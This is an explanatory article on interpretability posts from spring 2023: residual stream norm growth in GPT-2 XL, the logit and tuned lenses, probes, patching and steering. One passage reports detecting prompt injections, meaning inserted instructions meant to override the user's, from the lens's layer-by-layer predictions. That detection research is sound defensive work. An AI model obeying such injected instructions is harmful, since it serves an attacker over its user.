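# Smaller interpretability posts on the Alignment Forum, April to June 2023: residual stream norms, the tuned lens and Othello-GPT

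## The posts of spring 2023 and the concepts they rely on

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer what a trained neural network computes internally, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-2. In the spring of 2023, researchers published many smaller findings as short posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and on LessWrong, the larger discussion site where Alignment Forum posts also appear. LessWrong's index page *Interpretability (ML & AI)* lists more than two dozen items from April to June of that year.

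The best documented finding of the quarter comes from Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who reported on 7 May 2023 that the vectors inside GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, grow about 4.5% longer with each layer. Two results published in March also drew discussion and follow-up work during the quarter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 14 March 2023) presented a trained tool for decoding a model's prediction from its middle layers. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Neel Nanda, 29 March 2023) reported that a model trained on moves of the board game Othello represents the board linearly.

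Few of these posts were as polished as a journal article, and the writers said so. Nanda called the Othello post "an experiment in speedrunning research". The core results took about 20 hours, and Nanda expected errors in the finer details. Several posts were by-products of larger projects. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) posted *Minor sparse coding update* on 30 April, with ten slides on work they had done mostly in January and February. Nanda's *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), posted on 4 June, is an excerpt from *Attribution Patching* (2023), a much longer post of 16 March. The longer post recommends attribution patching mainly for generating hypotheses to examine with more rigorous methods.

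### How a pre-LN transformer processes a token

A GPT-type model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that might come next. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The model's 48 layers then add to the vector at each position, one after another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate.

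Each layer consists of two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Write $x_n$ for the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $n$. In a pre-LN transformer, which GPT-2 is, the layer then goes through these steps:

1. LayerNorm rescales a copy of $x_n$ to a fixed size. Attention reads this copy, together with the rescaled copies from earlier positions, and outputs a vector $a_n$.
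2. The layer adds $a_n$ to the residual stream, which is now $x_n + a_n$.
3. LayerNorm rescales a copy of this sum. The MLP reads the copy and outputs a vector $m_n$.
4. The layer adds $m_n$ as well.

The whole update is therefore

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n + m_n .$$

After 48 layers, the residual stream is the original embedding plus 96 sublayer outputs. A final LayerNorm follows, and then the unembedding matrix converts the vector into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

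In pre-LN, LayerNorm acts only on the copies that the sublayers read and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original transformer used post-LN, which normalises the sum after each addition, so the vector passed on from each sublayer has a fixed size, apart from a learned scaling. The steady lengthening that Heimersheim and Turner observed could hardly occur in such a model. Pre-LN prevailed because it is easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that its gradients neither explode nor vanish at the start of training, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes it as the current standard. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) discusses Peri-LN, a recently adopted variant that normalises what each sublayer writes as well as what it reads.

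Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel (25 in GPT-2 XL). For each position, a head first computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix $W_V$, takes the weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two matrices can be multiplied into one, $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix. The attention pattern determines which positions a head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes given those positions. With the pattern held fixed, a head is linear, so doubling the length of the vectors it reads would double the length of its output.

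An MLP is not linear. For an input $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

leaving out constant terms. Each $i$ is one neuron. The neuron compares the input with its own reading direction $k_i$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $f$ that suppresses most negative values, and writes a corresponding amount of its output direction $v_i$. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes 6,400 per layer in GPT-2 XL. Whatever a neuron or head writes stays in the stream until some later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do exactly this, since their reading and writing directions point almost opposite ways.

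Callum McDougall's *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* (2023), posted on 13 May, compares a transformer to a line of people, each holding a word and trying to guess the word held by the person in front. Attention heads are questions they shout to those behind them, and MLPs are the thinking each does alone. A footnote cites recent evidence that the norm of the residual stream decreases through the model, the reverse of what Heimersheim and Turner had reported for GPT-2 XL six days earlier.

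### What LayerNorm removes and what it keeps

McDougall concedes that LayerNorm has no real counterpart in the analogy, and Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations for simplicity. This omission is harmless for many purposes, but LayerNorm is what matters most for questions about the length of the residual stream.

A vector's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that after the division, the vector has norm $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, whatever its original norm. In GPT-2 XL, $d$ is 1600, so this norm is 40.

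A four-entry example shows how LayerNorm removes a vector's overall size but keeps its direction. The entries of $x = (5, -3, -1, -1)$ average zero, its norm is $\sqrt{25+9+1+1} = 6$, and its standard deviation is 3. LayerNorm gives $(1.67, -1, -0.33, -0.33)$, which has norm 2. Tripling the vector to $(15, -9, -3, -3)$ raises its norm to 18 but also triples its standard deviation, so LayerNorm gives the same four numbers. A sublayer therefore gets the same input whether the stream held $x$ or $3x$. The vector $(-3, 5, -1, -1)$ also has norm 6 but points in another direction, and LayerNorm gives a different result, $(-1, 1.67, -0.33, -0.33)$.

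Strictly, LayerNorm also discards one direction. Adding 10 to every entry of $x$ leaves the output unchanged, because subtracting the average removes the part of the vector along $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) therefore defines LayerNorm as removing the part along that uniform vector, then scaling what remains to norm $\sqrt{d}$.

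The size of a sublayer's output therefore matters only relative to the size of the stream. If a sublayer adds a vector of norm 2, that is a third of the length of $x$ but only a ninth of the length of $3x$. The same addition changes the direction of the longer vector much less, so later sublayers receive a smaller change. A layer has to write longer vectors to have the same influence on a longer stream.

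### The logit lens

The final LayerNorm and the unembedding turn the last residual stream vector into a prediction. Since every layer's vector has the same 1,600 entries, a researcher can apply the same two operations earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens. It takes $x_n$ from a middle layer, treats it as if no layers remained, and reads off

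$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(x_n)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding.

The results were interpretable, though nothing guaranteed that they would be. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the very early layers sometimes gave nonsense and somewhat later ones gave words of the right type. The distribution then moved steadily closer to the final one, often matching it well before the last layer. After the fragment "an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it was first "million" and later a comma; the correct token, "billion", never ranked first. In another text, where the rare word "plasma" had to be repeated, the correct token reached the top only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from earlier in the prompt.

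The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. Each layer could first rotate the whole vector, and the model would make the same predictions while the logit lens returned gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models do not do this. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so by default everything stays in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

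Readers' comments also led to a public correction of the post. After the first layer, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output more than the input token, and nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards its input almost at once. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the distance from the input instead. A jump remained after the first layer, but it was far smaller, and nostalgebraist added the new plots and withdrew the description of a sudden leap followed by a smooth approach.

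The original post included a caveat that has held up better. The logit lens shows only what a middle layer holds in the form of next-token scores, and the activations probably contain other information it misses. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a trained correction for each layer to address a different weakness, the drift in coordinates between layers. It caught on quickly, and by mid-May McDougall was passing on a reader's opinion that it had "basically superseded" the logit lens.

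### Features, probes and interventions

The logit lens only extracts predictions of the next token. Interpretability researchers more often want to find a feature, meaning a property of the input that a model computes and stores in its activations, such as the text being in French or a name having already occurred. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define the term more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but they call the notion "central yet elusive".

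According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store features as directions in activation space. How far an activation vector reaches along a feature's direction $w$ measures how strongly that feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single activation vector as lying more or less far along thousands of such directions at once. The classic evidence comes from word vectors in 2013, before transformers, where the step from "women" to "men" was roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses this example to explain the idea that one direction represents gender across different words. The hypothesis also fits well with LayerNorm, which preserves the proportions between features and loses only their common scale.

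A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use such directions to store more features than they have neurons, with some interference between them. Individual neurons then respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks designed to recover the features by rewriting an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In their April update, Sharkey and colleagues applied them to a tiny language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream and found directions for commas after numbers and for the full stop after "Mr". Other directions still seemed to mix several meanings. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* soon reproduced their core results in a model with 32 dimensions.

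Researchers still disagree about how much the linear representation hypothesis claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the usual wording is falsifiable, and argues that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside the model, the definition of the feature and the test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they treat as the same. The definition of the feature matters in the Othello case, where whether the board looks linear depends on how one describes the squares.

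Researchers usually test for a linear feature with a linear probe. They run the model on many labelled inputs and record the activations $x$ at one place. Keeping the model frozen, they then fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the property can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations, though the model may not use that information.

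To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One way is to push the activation along the probe's direction. Another is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that it is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names. In an example from *How to Think About Activation Patching*, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" while the researcher copies in one attention head's output from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that head very probably carried the information about the landmark.

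Nanda's main point in the June post is that the direction of copying changes what the experiment tests. Copying activations from the run with the desired answer into the other run finds those that are sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction finds those that are necessary. If two heads can each produce the behaviour alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. In both directions, the results apply to the prompts in the experiment, and the same head may do something quite different on other text.

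## Measuring activations: the residual stream grows layer by layer

Heimersheim and Turner's *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) combines two independent observations of this growth. Heimersheim first saw it in the 12-layer GPT-2 small during MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Turner later found it in GPT-2 XL. Neither knew of an earlier description, and they wrote the post mainly so that others could refer to it. When a reader asked about academic precedents, Heimersheim replied that the similar-sounding papers track norms during training, whereas the post compares norms across the layers of a trained model.

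### What they measured

The researchers had GPT-4 write dozens of passages resembling GPT-2's training text and added a few of their own. They ran these through GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and every position except the first, which holds a special start token and behaves differently. The average norms lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the norm grows by a nearly constant factor per layer. This factor averages about 1.045 from layer 5 to layer 41. Over all 48 layers, the norm rises from about 30 to more than 200.

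Some of their plots show the standard deviation of the vector's entries instead of its norm. TransformerLens, the software library they used, rewrites a model's weights so that the entries always average zero, without changing the model's predictions. The norm is therefore $\sqrt{1600} = 40$ times the standard deviation.

Most of the other open models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. In GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2, growth was faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage increase rose from layer to layer. In Heimersheim's original plot for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation grows from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, an average of 21% per layer. The 4.5% rate is therefore specific to GPT-2 XL. Total growth is roughly similar in the two models, but in GPT-2 small it happens over a quarter as many layers.

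The start token's norm instead rises sharply in the first layers, stays far above the others and falls again towards the end. Padding tokens, which fill up short prompts, also have U-shaped curves. Heimersheim and Turner point out that these positions cannot take in information from other positions, so their vectors hardly vary between prompts, and later layers can learn to cancel them. They suspect that the start token also explains a result in *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture had found that the largest single activation in each layer traced an upside-down U in the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Conjecture itself suggested that the last layers shrink these outliers because they would otherwise distort the prediction.

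Heimersheim and Turner were most surprised that the norm fell at ordinary positions in some EleutherAI models. They had expected norms only to rise, because sublayers receive the stream only after LayerNorm, which should make it hard for them to cancel anything. They wrote that perhaps these models can predict the LayerNorm scale well enough to do it anyway. A reader proposed a simpler cause, pointing out that all the declines occur in the last two layers, next to the unembedding, and that the Pythia models use a different tokenizer from GPT-2 and have more embedding parameters than the models they otherwise match. Conjecture's post also notes that GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while models of Pythia's type learn two. The reader admitted to expecting similar irregularities in the first layer, which the plots do not show, and nobody in the thread tested the idea.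 McDougall's analogy post links to the norm post, so its footnote about decreasing norms probably reports this finding with the direction reversed.

### What 4.5% per layer amounts to

At this rate the norm doubles about every 16 layers and grows by a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$ between layers 5 and 41. Suppose a sublayer writes a vector at layer 5 and nothing later adds to it or cancels it. The vector keeps its length while the stream's norm becomes 4.9 times larger, so after LayerNorm the sublayers at layer 41 receive the vector at about a fifth of its original strength.

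How much does a layer have to write to lengthen the stream by 4.5%? Turner's appendix gives a lower limit. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality), so for a stream $x$, attention output $a$ and MLP output $m$,

$$\frac{\|a\| + \|m\|}{\|x\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x + a + m\|}{\|x\|} - 1 = 0.045 .$$

The two sublayers must together write at least 4.5% of the stream's norm, which is enough only if both outputs point exactly along the stream. If their combined output is at right angles to the stream, its norm must be $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$ of the stream's, by Pythagoras' theorem. This is almost seven times the minimum for the same growth.

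### Why LayerNorm makes the growth puzzling

Heimersheim and Turner's first idea was that the growth compounds. Attention heads are linear once their attention patterns are fixed, so a residual stream with a larger norm would produce larger head outputs, which would increase the norm further in every layer.

LayerNorm rules this out because it rescales the stream before each sublayer, removing information about the stream's length. If every layer's output were the same size, the stream would grow at most linearly, and only as the square root of the number of layers if the outputs were orthogonal. But the measured outputs of both sublayers grow exponentially at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention outputs fall behind after about layer 30.

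Zach Furman argued in the comments that we should expect exponential growth. When a system applies similar steps repeatedly, small differences often grow or shrink by a constant factor per step, which is also why gradients explode or vanish in deep networks. Heimersheim objected that pre-LN transformers avoid vanishing gradients because every sublayer's output is added directly to the residual stream, and that such a training problem should make the weights look pathological rather than produce such a clean curve. Furman accepted the first point but saw the training problem as one symptom of a general property of dynamical systems. He also conceded that diverging trajectories don't necessarily mean growing norms and that LayerNorm complicates the matter. His argument makes exponential curves less surprising, but it doesn't identify what in GPT-2 XL produces the growth despite LayerNorm.

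The post considers two possibilities. One is that later layers simply have larger weights, so that the same input produces a longer output. The other is that some property of the stream survives LayerNorm and makes outputs longer, for instance the number of features present. A toy example in the post illustrates this second idea with two inputs of norm 1:

$$x = \tfrac12(-1, 1, -1, 1), \qquad y = \tfrac12(-1, 1, 1, 1).$$

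One neuron detects an alternating pattern, and another detects a difference between the first and third entries. Before the nonlinearity, their values are $(200, 0)$ for $x$ and $(100, 100)$ for $y$. The post then applies a sigmoid, which turns large positive values into 1, and gives the results as $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the first result should be $(1, 0.5)$, but the output for $y$ is still longer, with a norm of 1.41 against 1.12. Two inputs of equal length can therefore produce outputs of different lengths. If features accumulated from layer to layer, outputs could grow even if the weights did not. Heimersheim and Turner note that the effect is less neat with GELU, the nonlinearity GPT-2 uses.

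### Tests of the weights

To decide between these possibilities, they looked for growth that does not depend on what the stream contains. For attention, they computed the Frobenius norm of each head's OV matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This number measures how long the matrix's outputs are on random inputs. If the entries of $x$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

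$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 .$$

Heimersheim noticed the match numerically and asked in a footnote whether it was a theorem. A reader then found a proof. The OV norms grow at about the same rate as the real attention outputs, which favours larger weights as the explanation for the growth.

The absolute sizes did not fit so well. When Heimersheim and Turner passed a random vector through all 25 OV matrices of a layer and added the results, the sum was five times as long as the real attention output. They suggested that real heads may attend heavily to the start token and write little when they do, or that random vectors are a poor model of the stream. The factor of five follows from each head's OV norm roughly matching the real output, because 25 unrelated vectors of equal length add up to one $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times as long. This does not explain why 25 real heads together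 write no more than one head would on random input. Part of the reason may be that a head averages over several positions, and averaging vectors with different directions shortens them.

For the MLPs, they fed random vectors, normalised as LayerNorm would, into every layer. The inputs were statistically the same at each layer, so any growth in the outputs had to come from the weights. They report growth at the right rate only for layers 30 to 43. The outputs had much larger norms than real ones, and about four times as many neurons were active as on real inputs. Random vectors thus clearly differ from an MLP's normal inputs, so a failure to find growth would have proved little.

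They then looked for the part of the MLP responsible for the growth and were "very surprised" to find that no single weight norm grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did grow at that rate, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20. It also rose for random inputs, so the cause must lie in the weights. For a random input, a neuron's chance of being active depends only on its bias divided by the length of its reading direction, so biases that become less negative with depth could raise the share without making any matrix larger. Neither result accounts for the growth between about layers 20 and 30.

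Heimersheim and Turner also cite Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, an earlier survey of the GPT-2 models. It found that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while those that read from it stay roughly constant or drop quickly after a large start. This agrees with the larger-weights theory, but less so for GPT-2 XL, because the growth was much weaker in GPT-2 large and XL than in small and medium. The evidence for larger weights in GPT-2 XL is fairly good for attention and patchy for the MLPs. Heimersheim and Turner conclude that much of the stream's growth comes from the weights, though they do not fully understand the mechanism.

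### Why growth might be useful

These tests don't explain why training would produce such weights. The post's favoured explanation is that old features are hard to cancel and easy to overshadow. To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a sublayer has to write $-v$, but it reads $v/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation that LayerNorm has divided by. If it writes $-2$ times what it reads, it removes $v$ completely when $s = 2$, removes only half of it when $s = 4$, and overshoots to leave $-v$ when $s = 1$. Deletion is therefore reliable only where $s is predictable. Writing every new feature 4.5% larger avoids the problem, because older features then fade relative to newer ones without any layer having to cancel them.

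A reader remarked that this explanation seemed disconnected from the weight measurements, and Heimersheim agreed, writing "for Why we have only a guess". The guess is hard to refute. Rising norms fit it because cancellation is difficult, and the falling norms in the EleutherAI models fit it too if those models have learned to predict the scale. Another reader suggested multiplying the old stream by $1/1.045 \approx 0.957$ before each addition, and asked whether the growth would disappear. If the growth serves to make old information fade, a model trained this way should need it less. The thread contains no such experiment. Later researchers tested related predictions by removing layers' outputs and measuring the effective layer horizon, the number of preceding layers whose outputs a layer needs.

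Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, at first appeared to support the idea that growth is useful, because weights that grow exponentially ought to help the model enough to offset the penalty. Heimersheim and Turner did not know whether the GPT-2 models were trained with weight decay, but the OPT and GPT-Neo models were, and so was Pythia, at a tenth of the strength. A correction dated 7 May, the day of publication, weakened the argument. Many implementations exempt LayerNorm's learned scaling from weight decay, so a model can use that scaling to enlarge its outputs without penalty. TransformerLens merges the scaling into the neighbouring weight matrices, so some or all of the growth measured in the OV matrices may come from it.

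The correction raised another puzzle, because the ordinary weights should then shrink to almost nothing while the scaling compensates. Conjecture had already suspected something similar in Pythia, where MLP weight norms rose and then declined during training while the LayerNorm scaling tended to increase in later layers. Either way, the growth need not be useful if training does not penalize it.

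Heimersheim and Turner's second appendix contains a more direct difficulty. They had expected sublayer outputs to combine with the stream like independent random vectors, whose variances add. When they calculated the growth on this assumption, it came out far below what they observed. If $u$ is what a layer writes, then

$$\|x + u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x \cdot u + \|u\|^2 ,$$

and the last term is too small to account for the growth. The middle term has to be positive, so the outputs must point partly along the existing stream. As an illustration, take a layer whose output is 15% as long as the stream. At right angles, it would lengthen the stream by only 1.1%. To reach 4.5%, about 3.5% of the stream's length would have to lie along the stream's current direction.

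Heimersheim and Turner thought this correlation did not affect their argument, and they did not measure it. It does seem to matter for the favoured explanation, though the post does not draw this inference. A layer that writes along the existing stream strengthens what is already there, whereas overshadowing requires new directions. Some of the growth therefore appears to re-amplify old content. That content need not be information about the text. Conjecture had found a few dimensions with extreme values that persist across tokens and layers, and repeated additions to these would produce the same correlation. Heimersheim also thought it plausible that some circuits amplify information needed much later in the network. If so, most features fade while a few are maintained, and the calculation of a fifth applies only to features that no later layer amplifies.

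### What readers thought it implied

Turner thought this growth might help interpretability. An attention head can read what heads in earlier layers wrote, and such chains can act as "virtual heads". The number of possible chains grows exponentially with depth, which makes an exhaustive search for circuits hopeless. If old outputs fade, researchers might be able to ignore most long-range connections. Turner called this "naive speculation", and the measured growth supports only a mild version of it. If the residual stream grows 4.5% per layer, a vector that later layers leave unchanged still has 64% of its original relative size after ten layers.

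The reader who had questioned the explanation proposed studying "circuit economics". Circuits in a model share a limited number of weights and limited room in the residual stream, so they compete somewhat like firms. Some features are like consumer goods because they directly improve the next-token prediction, and the logit lens can find these. Others are like capital goods, useful only to later circuits. For example, a marker that a name has already occurred does not directly predict the next token, but it helps another head predict the right name. On this view, norm growth affects which circuits are worth having at each depth. The reader called the idea very speculative, and no measurements came of it in the thread.

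The finding had a more immediate use in a post about steering GPT-2 XL that Turner and four colleagues published on 13 May. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Anger" and "Calm", took the difference between the two residual streams at one layer, and added a multiple of it to the stream while the model processed other text. The size of the addition relative to the stream matters here too. The difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 was about as long as an ordinary activation there, so when they added ten times that difference, the intervention made up roughly ten elevenths of the stream.

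The same work includes a small check on whether the layers between 2 and 20 merely amplify the anger vector. Turner and colleagues took the vector from layer 2 and added it at layer 20, where it had some effect. Enlarging it about 2.9 times, to match the length of the layer-20 vector, made it more effective, but it still seemed weaker than the vector taken from layer 20 itself. The layers in between had evidently added something useful besides length.

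A later post on steering, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, reports that norms rise with depth in four model families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, though at different rates. A steering vector of fixed length therefore has less influence when added at a later layer, and its strength needs to be adjusted for the layer and the model.

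## Decoding and removing layers: the tuned lens and tests of the norm explanation

Decoding a middle layer reveals part of what the residual stream contains. Removing layers, or hiding their outputs from later ones, shows which parts the model depends on. The norm of the stream doesn't measure its content or whether later layers still need it.

### A trained correction for each layer

The logit lens depends on middle layers using roughly the same coordinates as the last layer, and it fails in several model families. At many layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, it gives very high probability to the input token being the next token as well. It also predicts poorly on GPT-Neo models.

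The tuned lens, whose description Belrose and colleagues last revised in November 2025, first passes the vector through an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_n(x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(A_n x_n + b_n)\big).$$

Each layer has its own $A_n$ and $b_n$. For GPT-2 XL, one such matrix has 2.56 million entries. The model stays frozen while training adjusts the two to minimise

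$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_n(x_n)\big)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the token that really came next, the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training the maps for a whole model takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

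Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens. In one comparison, they defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing. Prompts that a model learns late in training should also need more layers, so they compared prediction depth with the training step at which Pythia 12B settled on its answer. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. The largest gap was on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. The correlation there was 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens.

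They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions meant to override the user's. The sequence of predictions across layers separated prompts with injections from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector that used only the activations of one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine, so the result is weak evidence that the lens is a practical way to detect injections.

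### What the lens can and cannot show

A trained map can find information that the model itself does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing an activation's component along it with that component's average over many texts. They then removed the same directions from the model's own activations and measured the change in its final prediction. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions ranked similarly by their effect on the lens and on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

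This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model also uses, but the model may use it differently. Suppose layer 5 stores only that a text is about Paris, and the model doesn't compute that the next word is "France" until layer 20. If the two usually occur together, the map for layer 5 can learn to convert the Paris information into a prediction of "France", and the lens will show "France" fifteen layers early. Removing the Paris direction would change both the lens's output and the model's, so the causal check would not detect the error. The tuned lens therefore shows what an affine map can decode about the final prediction at each layer. To find out when the model computes that prediction, researchers have to intervene on the layers in between.

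After talking with Logan Riggs, who had worked on the tuned lens, the Forum user William S noted that the stream seems to undergo linear transformations between layers, so vectors from different layers may not be directly comparable. This would undermine two methods that read a model's weights directly. One interprets a neuron's weights by multiplying them with the unembedding and listing the tokens they favour. The other computes "virtual weights" between neurons in different layers, as the dot product $k_j \cdot v_i$ of a later neuron's reading direction with an earlier neuron's output direction. William S proposed translating between layers with the tuned lens maps, and also training a second set of maps to recover the input token, since the tuned lens maps are trained only to predict the output.

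The worry applies only partly to virtual weights. Since $v_i$ stays in the stream until something cancels it, $k_j \cdot v_i$ is the correct *direct* effect of one neuron on the other, apart from LayerNorm's rescaling. It leaves out how the layers in between respond to $v_i$. A tuned lens map summarises the average result of those responses, as far as they affect the final prediction, so a weight corrected with it would no longer measure a direct connection.

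Belrose and colleagues had tried a correction of this kind on the first method. They translated weight vectors from Pythia 125M through the lens and scored how similar in meaning the resulting tokens were. Scores rose for the real weights, but also for randomly shuffled ones. The gap between the two widened for five of the eight kinds of vector and narrowed slightly for the other three. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary experiments on larger models, and the correction, though reasonable, still has little evidence behind it.

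### The effective layer horizon

Belrose and colleagues also deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Deleting the first layer seriously damaged the predictions, but deleting any other barely changed their quality. This suggests that neighbouring layers do similar work. The experiment does not show how long a layer's output remains useful, because deleting a layer hides its output from all later layers at once.

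Turner defined a quantity that addresses this more directly, the effective layer horizon. Let $h_{n-k:n}$ be the sum of the attention and MLP outputs from only the last $k$ layers before layer $n$. Each layer with more than $k$ layers before it reads this sum instead of the full residual stream. The horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model's outputs or abilities stay "qualitatively unchanged". If the outputs of earlier layers fade as the norm grows, a large model should have a horizon well below its full depth.

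Joseph Miller ran the test. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have such a horizon, but in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss fell from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons towards the normal value of 3.14 as the horizon increased. It fell most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25. Miller interpreted this as something like an exponential decay in the importance of earlier layers.

Turner pointed out a confound in that longer horizons not only hide fewer outputs from each layer but also affect fewer layers. A horizon of 25, for example, changes nothing for the first 25 layers, which have no older outputs to lose. GPT-2 XL has 1,128 connections from an earlier layer to a later one. A horizon of 10 cuts 703 of them and a horizon of 25 cuts only 253, so the loss would fall with longer horizons even if old outputs never faded. One remedy is to enforce horizons of up to 20 only on layers 20 and later,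 though this would leave the earlier layers unstudied. The curve also approaches its baseline smoothly, so the exact horizon depends on how much extra loss one counts as a qualitative change.

Norm growth alone would not produce a sharp cutoff either, because after 25 layers of 4.5% growth, an unchanged vector still has a third of its original relative strength. If GPT-2 XL really can work without outputs that old, later layers have probably also copied or reworked the useful information in them.

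Turner added that *slower* norm growth probably lowers the horizon, but the mechanism implies the opposite. At 4.5% growth per layer, an old output loses half its relative strength in about 16 layers. At 2% this takes 35 layers, and at 10% only about 7. Slower growth keeps old outputs relatively strong for longer and should raise the horizon, so the remark may be a slip. The direction matters because Turner hoped that a simple measurement of norm growth would indicate how deep a model's circuits are, and reversing the relationship would make that measurement misleading.

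### Erasing earlier outputs

The overshadowing explanation assumes that layers cannot easily delete old features. A post from August 2023, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describes a model that does delete one. The model, gelu-4l, has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. For a head that writes a vector $b$, the measure of how much of it a later vector $a$ contains is the projection ratio

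$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

For one head in layer 0, the ratio rises to about 1 when the head writes to the stream, stays there through layer 1, and falls close to 0 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction, with a combined median ratio of −0.90 over 300 prompts. To test whether these heads were responding to the layer 0 head, the researchers subtracted its output from what the layer 2 heads copy and left the rest of the model unchanged, which eliminated most of the erasure.

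Erasure of this kind can mislead anyone who judges a component's effect from its output alone, as direct logit attribution does by applying the unembedding to that output. For the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", the method attributes a substantial push towards "State" over "University" to the layer 0 head. The attribution did not change when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so the head could hardly have been responding to the word "Michigan". Later heads had also removed most of its output. The October 2023 paper version concludes more generally that the method wrongly assumes a direction, once written, persists to the end of the model.

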